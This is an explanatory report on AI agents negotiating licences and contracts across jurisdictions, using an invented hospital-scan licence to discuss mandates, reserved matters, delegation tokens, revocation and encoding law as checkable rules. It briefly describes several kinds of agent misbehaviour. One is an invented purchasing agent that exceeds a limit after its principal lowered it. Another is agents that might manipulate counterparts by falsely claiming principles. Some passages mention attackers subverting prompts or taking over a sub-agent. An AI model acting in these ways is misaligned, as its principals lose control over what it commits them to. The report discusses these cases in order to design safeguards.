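# Negotiation between AI agents acting for different jurisdictions, and the referral of value conflicts to people

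## What it means for AI agents to negotiate across jurisdictions

Automated negotiation is bargaining in which software makes some or all of the offers. A person or organisation gives a program a goal and some limits, the program exchanges proposals with the other side, and the two sides either agree on terms or make no deal. Companies already use such programs to buy packaging, freight and software. Negotiating across jurisdictions is more difficult because, unlike in most of those purchases, the two sides answer to different laws and sometimes disagree about what anyone may sell at all. A program that negotiates prices well can then reach a question it should not decide, so someone must set it up beforehand to stop and refer that question to a person.

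### The basic terms

The *agent* is the AI system that negotiates, and the *principal* is the person, firm, agency or state for which it acts. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a division of labour in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries and the system works out the steps. Lawyers, however, use "agent" to mean a person with the power to bind another. An AI system has no legal personality, and lawyers dispute whether the law of agency can apply to it.

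A *jurisdiction* is a territory or body with its own binding rules, such as France, Texas or the European Union. Jurisdictions can overlap, so a hospital in Lyon is subject to both French and EU rules.

An agent's *mandate* is its written authority. It sets out the agent's goals and limits, what it may sign, and what it must refer to people. A *reserved matter* is a subject that the mandate forbids the agent to decide. A mandate is useful only if the agent is working from the current version. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an invented example in which a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware, realises partway through the talks that it meant $10,000, and corrects the figure in its own systems. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes the deal above the new limit. Because the seller is another organisation,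 the company's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

Finally, *negotiation* is the exchange of proposals in search of an agreement. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020), a set of guidelines drafted for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, defines an agreement as mutual consent to a commitment about future behaviour. The definition is deliberately broad and includes promises that no court would enforce.

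### Firms, agencies and states

Who the principals are determines what kind of agreement their agents can reach.

A German clinic chain that buys scanners from a supplier in Texas will normally specify in the contract which law governs it, and Hollis treats such a clause as the evidence that a contract exists. The clause does not free either firm from export controls or privacy law at home, so agents for the two firms need to know those rules as well as the price.

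Agreements between public agencies of different states are hard to classify. Suppose the food-safety agencies of two countries agree to share inspection results. In Hollis's terms, this is an inter-institutional agreement. It may be a treaty, a contract or a political commitment (a promise without legal force), depending on its wording, the circumstances and what the agencies do afterwards. States also differ on which agreements their agencies can make. Some authorise ministries to conclude treaties on matters within their competence, while Colombia does not recognise its ministries' agreements as binding under international law.

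Two states that divide the fish in a shared sea would ordinarily do it by treaty, a written agreement under international law. In the guidelines, "shall", "must" and "undertake" point towards a treaty, while "should", "seek" and "intend" point towards a political commitment, though no single word is decisive. A language model that changes "should" to "shall" for style therefore moves the text closer to a treaty, and some states judge an agreement by its text, subject and context, regardless of what the drafters meant.

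### A licence for hospital scans

An invented case will show these terms at work. A health agency in jurisdiction A holds hospital scans and may license them to a research institute in jurisdiction B. Each side uses an agent, and both sides intend a contract. Four matters are open:

- the fee;
- how long the institute may keep the scans;
- where the institute processes them;
- whether B's security service may obtain them.

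The last matter differs from the rest because the security service is not part of the talks. The institute can promise not to volunteer the scans, but B's law could still compel it to hand them over.

### Four ways to disagree

The agency and the institute have a *difference of interest* over the fee. The agency wants a higher fee and the institute wants a lower one, but each may well prefer some figure in between to no licence. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that most strategic dealings are like this, with the parties' aims neither identical nor wholly opposed. That leaves room for a *package trade*, in which a party gives way on an issue that matters less to it in return for a gain on one that matters more. The institute might, for instance, pay a higher fee to keep the scans longer.

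The dispute over the retention period may also rest on a *factual disagreement*. The institute says other researchers will need the scans for years after publication to check its results, while the agency says a much shorter period is enough. Evidence from earlier studies, or from a statistician both trust, could prove one of them wrong. Splitting the difference is a poor method here because there is no reason to expect the correct answer to lie in the middle.

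A *rule conflict* arises when the parties cannot obey the binding rules of both jurisdictions under the proposed terms. Suppose A's law keeps patient scans on servers in A, and B's law requires the institute to store the data behind its published research in B. A fee cannot resolve this conflict, but different terms might. The institute could run its analysis on A's servers and take home only the measurements, if measurements count as the data under B's rule.

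Access by the security service can raise a *value conflict*, which is a clash over commitments that at least one party will not trade for money or other gains, or over what counts as fair. The agency may believe that patients gave up their scans for care and research, and that no payment justifies exposing them to a foreign security service. Officials in B may believe just as firmly that no institution on their soil can exempt itself from a lawful security demand. An agent that mistakes the agency's refusal for an opening bid will keep raising the fee, even though no fee would change the agency's answer.

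The opposite mistake is also possible. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI agents should reason about values and norms as well as individual preferences, and make commitments to each other on that basis. It leaves open how to prevent an agent from manipulating others by falsely claiming a principle. A single matter can also involve conflicts of both rules and values. If B's law compels disclosure and A's law forbids it, the security question is also a rule conflict, and a legal fix would not resolve the moral objection.

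### From bidding programs to language models

Researchers were building negotiating programs well before language models existed. *Negotiation decision functions for autonomous agents* (1998), by Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings, gave agents formulas for choosing their next offer based on the time left before a deadline, the resources remaining or the other side's recent behaviour. By 2001 the field was large enough for a survey of game-theoretic, heuristic and argumentation-based approaches, according to *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026). The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition later gave researchers a common test. Its agents bargain over several issues, and a utility function fixed in advance scores each possible deal.

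These agents exchanged structured offers rather than sentences. Somebody had to list every issue and option before the talks began, which made the agents easy to compare, but they could not handle an objection that nobody had encoded. The approach still works well when there are few issues. In 2022 Green and Plunkett trained agents on past transactions from eBay's Best Offer system, where buyer and seller negotiate only over price, and came close to the best achievable result for the buyer.

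AI negotiators began using language in a 2017 experiment called DealOrNoDeal, in which models learned to divide bundles of items by talking as well as by choosing. In 2022 a team at Meta reached human-level play in Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and break promises, by combining a language model with a planning module that proposed joint moves. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes such models as adding persuasion in ordinary language to numerical bargaining.

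*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that AI agents had begun negotiating legal contracts with each other by 2023. It also describes a competition in which entrants wrote instructions for language-model agents and the organisers ran about 120,000 negotiations between them. The older research remains in use. For example, *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark of trade negotiation between language-model agents, cites the 1998 paper.

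### What companies and governments use in late 2026

Supplier negotiation is the most developed use of AI negotiation. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, sort company systems by how much they do without a person. An assisted system flags a contract due for renewal and drafts the new one, and a person sends it. A semi-autonomous system accepts clauses the company has approved in advance, or moves a price within set limits; at the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. A fully autonomous system closes the deal without human approval, as Walmart's does when it negotiates restocking terms for low-margin goods the company buys often.

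By July 2026 Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale to agree binding terms, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026). Walmart's system, made by Pactum, handles payment terms and price discounts (Procurement Magazine, 2026). Such systems appeal to large firms because they have thousands of small suppliers whose contracts no buyer has time to discuss. An article reposted by Human Progress cites an estimate that one bot can hold 2,000 negotiations at once. Some deals are bigger. Vertice (2026), which sells an agent for software purchases, reported in September that it had handled $500 million of spending across more than 4,000 negotiations, an average of at most about $125,000 each.

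These deployments are quite different from the hospital scans. The software appears to negotiate mostly with people at small suppliers rather than with other agents. Differences in law also play little part in the bargaining. Revilla and Saenz's closest example is IDEXX Laboratories, which used AI to identify which of its more than 70 suppliers were vulnerable to Russian sanctions, so that it could adjust its contracts in time.

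The evidence on agents that buy for consumers is thinner. Walmart's chief technology officer, Suresh Kumar, told reporters in July 2025 that the company was "all in on agents" (Fortune, 2025), but he was describing its direction and didn't say how many purchases agents had completed. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) pitted buyers' agents against sellers' agents in an experiment, and treated everyday shopping of that kind as a near-future prospect.

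Governments use AI widely, but their use of agents is much less visible. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) found that 35 of the 36 member countries it covered in 2025 used AI in at least one area of government, and 13 used it in policymaking. The United States and Germany did not take part. Those totals include chatbots and document sorting, so they are weak evidence of how much governments use agents.

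The United Arab Emirates made the boldest announcement in April 2026, when it set out to move half of its government sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. Its prime minister described the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" in remarks published by the Dubai Media Office. The first four agents followed in May, including one for procurement. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes that agent as supporting procurement teams and streamlining sourcing, but doesn't mention a power to negotiate or sign. The project's later strategic track has the motto "human leads, AI enables", according to Middle East AI News' *UAE launches strategic track for federal Agentic AI project*.

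### Whether an agent can commit a state

As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any state lets an AI agent commit it internationally, though a secret delegation would leave no public trace. In three public examples, AI has a role in preparation, but a person still does the negotiating. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that the US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI and runs an internal system, StateChat, across the department. The Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training is testing a tool that draws negotiating advice from American diplomatic records. In November 2026, the Russian envoy Kirill Dmitriev said that AI helps to prepare for talks and can be asked to redraft an agreement to reflect Russia's position more fully (Russian news agency APN, 2026).

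Forecasts give AI a larger role in negotiation than it has in practice. Andrew Moore of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told WBHM in *Is AI the future of America’s foreign policy?* that AIs might eventually open a negotiation and leave the final pieces to people. The Belfer Center's *AI-Powered Diplomacy* predicts that AI will remain a tool for diplomats in the short term, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation urges governments to test diplomatic agents in low-stakes settings before deploying them.

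Existing treaty law is also written for human representatives. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines "full powers" as a document designating "a person or persons" to represent the state (text from Latvia's official gazette, Latvijas Vēstnesis). *Treaty-Following AI* explores a future in which states deploy agents built to obey treaties, but its case depends on overcoming technical, legal and political obstacles that remain.

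### The steps of a negotiation

No deployed system handles a cross-border deal from the grant of authority through to its legal consequences while also referring value conflicts to people. Some proposals cover part of this process. *AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that spend money, models a negotiation as eight states with thirteen permitted moves between them, and adds a rule check that either approves a payment or sends it to a person for review. The rules cover matters such as the amount, time, recipient and remaining budget, so a clause giving B's security service access to the scans would not trigger a review if the payment met the rules.

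For the hospital scans, the full sequence would run as follows.

1. **Authority.** The agency and the institute each give their agent a mandate, and each agent proves to the other that it has one.
2. **Limits.** Each side turns the rules of its jurisdiction into limits that software can check, such as a list of places where processing is lawful.
3. **Bargaining.** The agents exchange offers on the fee and the retention period. They are looking for the *zone of possible agreement*: the terms that both parties prefer to no deal and that no binding limit forbids.
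4. **Detection of conflict.** The agency's agent finds that the institute's draft leaves the scans open to B's security service, and that its own mandate makes this a reserved matter.
5. **Escalation.** The agent stops on that issue and passes the decision to authorised people, together with a structured record of the dispute, the *conflict flag*.
6. **Human settlement.** Officials of the agency and the institute change the terms, accept them or give up the licence. They may need B's government in the room, since only B can change what its security service may demand.
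7. **Legal effect.** If the parties conclude the licence, the law has to determine whom it binds. Rules of *attribution* treat what a system did as the act of a particular person or state, and they help to decide who answers for it if the scans end up somewhere the licence forbids.

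## How an agent receives, proves and loses its authority

Before the health agency's agent can make an offer, someone at the agency has to decide what the agent may offer, and the institute needs good reason to believe that the agency will honour what its agent agrees to. Organisations handle this for their staff with job titles, letters of appointment and signing limits. These methods work less well for software, which can run in several copies at once and make a dozen offers before anyone reads the first. An agent's authority therefore has to be in a form that other software can check at every step.

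### Writing the mandate

The natural author of the mandate is the official who could grant the licence in person, since nobody can pass on a power they lack. Suppose this is the agency's director of data. A short version might read:

1. **Task.** Negotiate a licence of 40,000 hospital scans with the research institute in B, for one named study.
2. **Fee.** Seek €500,000. Accept no less than €300,000.
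3. **Retention.** Seek three years. Accept up to seven, if the minimum fee rises by €20,000 for each extra year.
4. **Processing.** The scans stay on servers in A. The institute may take home measurements that identify no patient.
5. **Reserved matters.** Neither accept nor refuse the following, but refer them to the director: (a) access to the scans by any police, security or intelligence service; (b) any use beyond the named study; (c) any term that departs from what the agency told patients.
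6. **Signature.** Sign only if the terms satisfy clauses 2 to 4 and the director has settled in writing every reserved matter that arose.
7. **Sub-agents.** Engage one sub-agent to research B's law. It may make no offers and engage no others.
8. **Duration.** Valid for 90 days. The director or her deputy may revoke it at any time. Check the agency's register before every offer and before signing.

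The €300,000 in clause 2 is the agency's *reservation value* for a three-year licence, meaning the worst terms it would accept. For a seven-year licence, the reservation value is €380,000.

Under the limits in clauses 2 to 4, the agent turns down an offer of €250,000 from the institute. But under clause 5, it may neither accept nor refuse proposed wording that would let B's security service see the scans. A refusal could end talks that the director might have saved, for instance by asking B's government for an assurance.

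Giving a language model these eight clauses as a prompt would not be enough to control it. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that plain language is too ambiguous, and too easy for an attacker to subvert, to be the only control. They propose that a language model translate the official's words into formal rules, that the official correct and approve the rules, and that ordinary software enforce them. They leave for later work how reliably a model makes that translation.

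Their scheme relies mainly on limits to resources, such as files and databases, because software can list these and block access to them. For example, the agency could give its agent no login to the scan archive. A counterpart who tricked the agent would then still get no scans. The fee is also easy to check. Clause 5(a) is much harder to check, because the institute may promise only, in its draft, to "comply with lawful requests from public authorities", which doesn't mention security services. One remedy South and colleagues describe is to refer anything the rules neither approve nor forbid to a person by default. However, people who receive too many requests start approving them unread.

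### Proving it to the other side

The institute's agent has to establish both which system it is dealing with and what that system may do. Knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether to allow it (Flanagan, 2026, *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*).

The scheme from South and colleagues answers both questions with technology that most people already use. OAuth 2.0 is the protocol that lets an app read a person's calendar without knowing the password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. For the hospital scans, the extended version would work like this:

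1. The director logs in to an OpenID provider, a service that vouches for her identity. The provider issues an ID token, which is a signed record of who she is.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. An agent-ID token identifies this agent and can also describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. She signs a *delegation token*, which authorises the agent to act for her. It contains the scope of the authority, an expiry date, an address for checking whether she has revoked it, and a hash of each of the other two tokens. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
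4. The agent presents the tokens when talks open.
5. The institute's agent checks the signatures, confirms that the hashes match, and compares the scope with the deal under discussion. The agency's agent runs the same checks on the institute's agent.

Both sides have to trust the provider, which is awkward when they are in different jurisdictions. South and colleagues also warn that a provider can track an agent's dealings across services, and a ministry may not want a foreign company to know whom its agent is talking to. As an alternative, they discuss the *verifiable credential*, a signed statement that the holder can show directly to the other side, revealing only the necessary parts.

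Neither method shows that the director herself has the power to license scans, because a valid signature proves only that she signed. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking an agent against the same record of powers that governs the organisation's human staff, and repeating the check each time someone relies on the agent's authority. A repeated check would have stopped the purchasing agent that closed a deal under an outdated $20,000 limit. The protocol also sets aside part of the spending limit before it issues a single-use credential, so two copies of an agent cannot both spend the same budget.

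Payment systems have a narrower tool. *Provable Authority* reports that in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user's authorisation is a signed mandate, tied by a hash to the contents of the transaction. This could keep the institute's agent within its budget, but it does nothing about the security service.

As of early December 2026, there is no settled standard for how an agent receives, proves and loses its authority. NIST, the US standards institute, holds that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them, but its work on how to do this is at an early stage. The draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) invited comments until April on a possible demonstration project. The number of proposals is growing at the Internet Engineering Task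 Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, found two independent ones with the same name, AAuth. The OAuth group can also discuss a proposal for a long time without it becoming a standard (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*).

The protocols that agents already use to communicate provide only some of the controls the agency needs. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey from November, reports that Agent-to-Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for agents that work together, provides standard ways to authenticate each end of a connection and to state broad permissions. A broad permission might let an agent negotiate licences, but the agency needs one that covers this licence, on these terms, with three subjects excluded. For that, it would have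 to rely on research proposals or build its own system.

### What treaty law asks of human envoys

States have long needed to know whether foreign envoys can commit their governments. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets rules for this, and three of its articles are useful for designing an agent's mandate.

Under Article 7, an envoy proves authority to represent a state by producing a document called full powers. The document isn't needed if the states' practice or other circumstances show that they meant to do without it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host state without full powers, but needs them to bind the home state to the treaty, unless the states meant to do without them.

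Under Article 8, an act by an envoy who had no authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The International Law Commission, which drafted the articles, gave the example of a 1951 convention on the names of cheeses. One delegate signed it for both Norway and Sweden, although it appears that only Norway had authorised him. Later ratification made up for the missing authority.

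Article 47 covers envoys who had authority but ignored a specific restriction on it. The state can invoke the breach to invalidate its consent only if it told the other negotiating states about the restriction beforehand. Those states can therefore rely on an envoy's apparent powers, and a government that keeps its instructions secret bears the risk that its envoy disobeys them.

None of these articles governs the hospital scans, because the licence is a contract, and contract law has its own rules on agents who exceed their authority. But Article 47 still illustrates the difficulty of deciding how much of a mandate to disclose. The agency has good reason to tell the institute which matters are reserved, since the institute could then hardly claim it thought the agent could settle them. The agency has equally good reason to hide the €300,000 figure, because the institute would offer that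 amount if it knew.

The agency should disclose only part of the mandate. It can show the institute the task, the processing rule, the reserved matters, the signing conditions and the expiry date, and withhold the figures in clauses 2 and 3. Verifiable credentials suit this well. The agency then has to enforce the hidden limits itself, with software that blocks any offer below the minimum before it is sent, because it cannot expect the institute to respect limits it has not seen.

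Another diplomatic safeguard would be easy to apply to agents. An envoy can sign *ad referendum*, which means subject to confirmation by the government at home. If the director must confirm every agreement an agent makes, the agent is slower, but an error in its mandate causes a delay instead of a bad licence.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Clause 7 lets the agency's agent engage another agent to research B's law. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, sets out a framework for this kind of delegation. It defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that allocates a task and transfers authority, responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and some basis for trust. These three transfers work quite differently from one another.

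An agent should give a sub-agent less authority than it holds itself. The sub-agent needs to read the draft licence and search B's statutes, so it receives permission only for those two things. An attacker who takes it over can read the draft but can't make an offer.

*Responsibility* is the duty to do the work, and here it passes in full to the sub-agent. Under the framework, the delegating agent would divide a task until someone can verify each part. For example, the agency's lawyers could check the answer to "list every law in B under which a public body can demand research data, with the text of each", but "find out whether the deal is safe" is too vague to verify.

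*Accountability* runs back up the chain, so if agent X engages Y and Y engages Z, X holds Y liable for Z's mistakes and Y has to recover its loss from Z. The paper acknowledges that long chains can leave nobody answerable, and proposes "liability firebreaks", which are set points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask its human principal for renewed authority.

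The option of accepting liability is weaker than it looks, because an AI system's promise to pay is worthless unless a company with money guarantees it. For a public agency, the proposal's other option, stopping to ask, is more useful. The paper reports no experiment, so it is unclear how well the framework works in practice.

Tomašev and colleagues also suggest giving more freedom to agents with a good record, and requiring more human control where a task is critical, hard to reverse or a matter of judgement. I expect the first idea to help little here, because a good record in buying packaging is almost no evidence of how an agent will handle medical data. The second supports clause 5, because the agent can withdraw an offer on the fee before signature, but nobody can recall a scan that a security service has copied.

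OAuth alone cannot enforce the principle that authority should shrink as it is delegated. Its token exchange can record that the director authorised the agent and the agent authorised the sub-agent, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) explains that recording this chain does not narrow the authority passed along it. Tomašev and colleagues propose tokens to which each holder can add restrictions before passing them on. *AIP* (2026), which offers its own protocol, says they supplied no implementation.

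*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes how a verifier could check such a chain. The verifier starts with the last agent and works back to the original grant. At each link it checks the signature, confirms that the new permission is narrower than the one it came from, and looks for a revocation. A request for wider authority is invalid. If any link fails, the whole chain fails. The verifier never relies on an earlier result.

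*Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists several ways to restrict delegation. It can be limited to a condition, such as a particular region, to a set period, or to a certain depth, or it can require the approval of several principals. The agency's sub-agent would have a depth of zero because it may not engage anyone else.

A token cannot limit what an agent already knows. If the agency's agent mentions the €300,000 minimum while explaining the task, the sub-agent has that figure permanently, and the company that runs the sub-agent may have it too. The safest instruction includes only the information the sub-agent needs.

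### Revoking authority during talks

Suppose that on day 40 a newspaper reports on the licence and the minister orders a halt. The director marks the mandate as revoked in the agency's register. An hour earlier, the agent had accepted the institute's latest terms, and that acceptance is still queued for processing on the institute's system.

Revocation may come too late to stop a task the agent has already set in motion. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe how an agent's authority can remain in effect after the agent is gone, through queued messages, scheduled jobs, reservations and credentials it has passed on. Revoking a token prevents its further use wherever someone checks it, but a job that has already passed the check may run without another one. Shutting down the agent does not stop a job on another organisation's computer either.

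The remedy has two parts. The principal first retires the old authority at its source, so that nobody can issue new permissions under it. Each receiving system then sets up a "fence", a barrier at the point where a message takes effect, which rejects anything that still depends on the retired authority. In a small test without real service providers, cancelling the task or retiring the authority only at its source let an already scheduled action through in all three runs. Combining the retirement with a fence blocked the action in both runs that used it.

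The method reports that the old authority is fully closed, that some of it is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient. Silence never counts as proof of closure, so if the institute's system can supply no evidence, the agency cannot get a finding that the old authority is fully closed. Anything that took effect before the fence was in place stays in effect.

When two organisations are in different jurisdictions, one needs the other's help to revoke its agent's authority. The agency cannot install a fence on the institute's computers, but it can ask the institute to agree, before the first offer, that its system will check the agency's register at the moment of each acceptance, before the acceptance takes effect. The queued acceptance on day 40 would then fail.

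Revocation can also go too far. If the sub-agent researching B's law also works for A's education ministry, shutting it down would stop work that the ministry still wants. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a scheme that removes one line of authority but leaves a shared agent running as long as it has another.

### Whose wishes the mandate expresses

All of these mechanisms can work as designed while the agent pursues the wrong goals. A signature proves that the director approved the mandate, but she is only one official in a government whose departments may disagree. The finance ministry wants a high fee, the privacy regulator wants the scans back in three years, and the science ministry wants the study to go ahead on almost any terms. Clause 3 implicitly settles this dispute by pricing an extra year of retention at €20,000.

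Requiring several signatures would at least force the ministries to look at that number, though they would still have to decide what it should be. The group approval in *Overlaying Governance* could make the mandate valid only if, say, three of four ministries sign. If they cannot agree on the number, they should make retention beyond three years a reserved matter and accept that the agent will have to ask more often.

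Preferences can also be *incomplete*, which means that for some pairs of deals the principal neither prefers one nor regards them as equally good. The director may be sure that she wants a higher fee and a shorter retention period, but have no view on whether €450,000 for six years beats €330,000 for three. Most negotiating software needs a score for every deal, so it will score both of these, and the software then makes the agency's policy. Interviews before the talks, like the intake interviews in the Project Deal marketplace experiment, can fill some of the gaps. For the rest, the mandate should require the agent to bring both deals back to the director.

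The description of the agent's role can also distort its behaviour. A developer may well begin the prompt with a sentence such as "You represent the health agency of A and protect its patients". Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, tested whether such descriptions affect the choices language models make.

The experiment was a game with four players: an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each player chose once between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, without seeing the others' choices. The researchers varied whether the players received a persona, a short description of their identity and motives, and whether they saw a full table of payoffs or had to infer the payoffs from a story. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters played 53 scenarios five times under each of the four conditions.

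The measure was how often the players reached a *Nash equilibrium*, an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only its own action. In 41 scenarios, the environmentally friendly outcome was an equilibrium and the selfish one was not, and the reverse was true in the other 12.

With personas, the models almost never reached equilibrium in the 12 selfish scenarios, even when given the payoff table. With the table but no personas, Qwen2.5-32B reached it in 90% of runs and Qwen2.5-7B in 65%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B never reached it under any condition. The wording of the persona also affected the outcome. Across seven versions, a single scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model.

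Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress attention to payoffs, but their results for the 41 friendly scenarios complicate that conclusion. Among players without personas, showing the payoff table cut how often Qwen2.5-32B reached equilibrium from 96.1% to 16.6%, and how often Mistral-7B did from 98.0% to 50.2%. The payoffs in these scenarios supported cooperation, so models that had simply started to follow them should not have done so much worse. The table may have pushed the models towards selfish play, or its 16 rows of numbers may have confused them. Either way, removing the persona does not reliably produce an agent that follows its mandate.

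The study tested social roles rather than nationalities, its players could not talk or make counteroffers, and its models were small and are now old. It therefore cannot show that a current model would bargain differently as "the agent of A", but it gives the agency a good reason to test for this before talks begin. The agency could run the same mandate against a simulated institute many times, with the national identity, without it and in several wordings, and compare the resulting fees and retention periods. If a change in the prompt's wording moves the typical deal by €50,000, the wording is determining terms that the director believes she set in clauses 2 and 3.

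## Turning each jurisdiction's rules into limits an agent can check

The mandate of the agency's agent requires the scans to stay on servers in A, a limit the director had to include because A's law requires it. Other laws in A and B restrict the licence in ways the mandate doesn't cover, so the agent needs to know whether a term would be lawful in both jurisdictions before offering it. Ordinary software can work this out for some rules. Other rules call for judgement, and the most an agent can safely do with those is prepare the question for a person.

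### Writing a legal rule as a program

Programmers have been turning statutes into software since the 1980s, when a team encoded the British Nationality Act in Prolog, a language built on logical rules. The practice is now known as *rules as code*. *Code-as-Auditor* (2026) offers a useful template for it, which separates when a rule applies, what counts as compliance and what legal effect follows. In that form, A's storage rule would read:

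1. **Applicability.** The licence covers patient scans.
2. **Compliance.** Every server that stores the scans is in A.
3. **Legal effect.** If the rule applies and the licence doesn't comply, the licence is unlawful.

To run this check, a program needs only the type of data and the list of server locations, and the draft licence contains both.

Now suppose A's law also lets people abroad view patient data only if their jurisdiction gives the data "adequate protection". The rule applies to the institute's researchers because they would log in from B to work on A's servers. Compliance is harder to determine, because B may have both a strict privacy law and a security service that can override it, and no fact in the licence determines whether that combination is adequate. Lawyers call such wording *open-textured* because it leaves some cases to judgement.

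European law shows how hard that judgement can be. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may send personal data to a country outside the EU if an official decision has found the country's protection adequate. Otherwise, the company needs appropriate safeguards or an exception. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's Court of Justice struck down one such decision on the United States in 2015 because American surveillance law allowed too much access to data and gave Europeans no effective remedy. It struck down the replacement on the same grounds on 16 July 2020. A program that relied on the replacement to approve a transfer on 15 July would have been wrong to approve the same transfer a day later. The court also held that a company relying on standard contract clauses must itself assess whether the destination's law undermines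 them.

The agency can partly avoid this problem by encoding the question "Is B on our regulator's current list of adequate jurisdictions?", which a program can answer. The regulator has already made the judgement, and the program only looks it up. If B isn't on the list, someone has to make the judgement now.

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) examined four years of decisions on German hospitals, which must perform a minimum number of certain procedures to keep offering them. Insurers can challenge a hospital's entitlement if they have "justified substantial doubts". Among the hospital sites below the threshold, the share that were entitled anyway rose from 34% to 64%. A program could compare each hospital's numbers with the threshold, but it couldn't encode the insurers' judgement.

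Even rules that look clear need interpretation. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a temporary copy on a researcher's screen in B counts as storage. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) argues that code is always more specific and less flexible than the law behind it, which lets programmers build in their own interpretation. Bae cites an exercise in which legally trained people encoded the Australian Copyright Act and produced different programs unless they first agreed on key terms. The agency and the institute should therefore agree on what "stores" means before either side's software checks anything.

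Rules about when a law takes effect can also cause errors. Bae wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies counted as small or medium-sized, and compared its answers with 10,901 of the companies' own annual disclosures. It agreed with 83–86% of them. Agreement rose to 89–90% when Bae added a single transitional provision, found in an addendum rather than the main text of the law, that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. Most researchers grade such programs against answers written by someone who has read the same law, which would not reveal an error that both this person and the programmer made.

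Language models now do some of the translation. In *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026), a model turned Article 6 of the GDPR, which lists the lawful grounds for using personal data, into if-then rules and a matching program, and legal experts then corrected both. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour, in which models translate, formal systems verify and people adjudicate. Some checking is clearly necessary, because in an earlier experiment described in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026), evaluators judged only 60% of GPT-4's structured versions of legislation to be at least as good as manual ones.

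### Testing a term before offering it

Once both sides have encoded the rules they can, the agency's agent can check each draft term against both sets. Every check needs three possible results: lawful, unlawful, or referred to a person. With only the first two, the software would have to return an answer on adequate protection that the encoded rules don't provide.

The table shows four draft terms, with some further invented rules for B.

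| Draft term | A's rules | B's rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute pays €400,000 from a bank in B | No limit | The institute must report payments above €100,000 | Offer it, and have the institute report the payment |
| The institute copies the scans to servers in B | Breaks the storage rule | Meets the rule on keeping research data in B | Do not offer it |
| The scans stay in A and only measurements go to B | Meets the storage rule | Unclear whether measurements count as the research data | Ask a lawyer in B |
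| Researchers log in from B to view the scans | Depends on "adequate protection" | No rule against it | Refer it to the director |

The institute is the natural source for B's rules because it already has to obey them. But it also wants the licence, so it has a reason to interpret those rules in its own favour. The agency would be wise to have its own lawyer check any of B's rules that the deal depends on.

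Privacy laws that use the same terms can set different conditions for sending personal data abroad. *Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance* (2026) found that all 21 jurisdictions it covered allow personal data to go abroad in some form. But Brazil and Colombia accept a person's consent as an ordinary basis for the transfer, while the GDPR treats consent as an exception. If the agency copied a consent check from Brazilian software into a European system, that system could approve transfers that the GDPR forbids.

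A term that is lawful when an agent checks it may be unlawful by the time the parties sign. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that repeats the check at each act, using the legislation and court decisions in force at that moment. It separates clauses that software can evaluate mechanically from those that need interpretation. The paper lists empirical validation of the design among the open questions.

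### Project Mandala

The closest working example is Project Mandala, which tested whether software could check a cross-border payment against the rules of two countries before any money moved. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, ran the project with the central banks of Australia, South Korea, Malaysia and Singapore. A bank about to send a payment faces the same problem as an agent about to make an offer, although Mandala involves no negotiation.

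Each participating bank runs a *node*, which has three parts according to BIS's *Streamlining cross-border transaction compliance* (2024):

- The *messaging layer* carries encrypted messages directly between nodes, with no intermediary.
- The *rules engine* holds a library of encoded rules and picks out those that apply.
- The *proof engine* carries out the checks and produces evidence that each one was passed.

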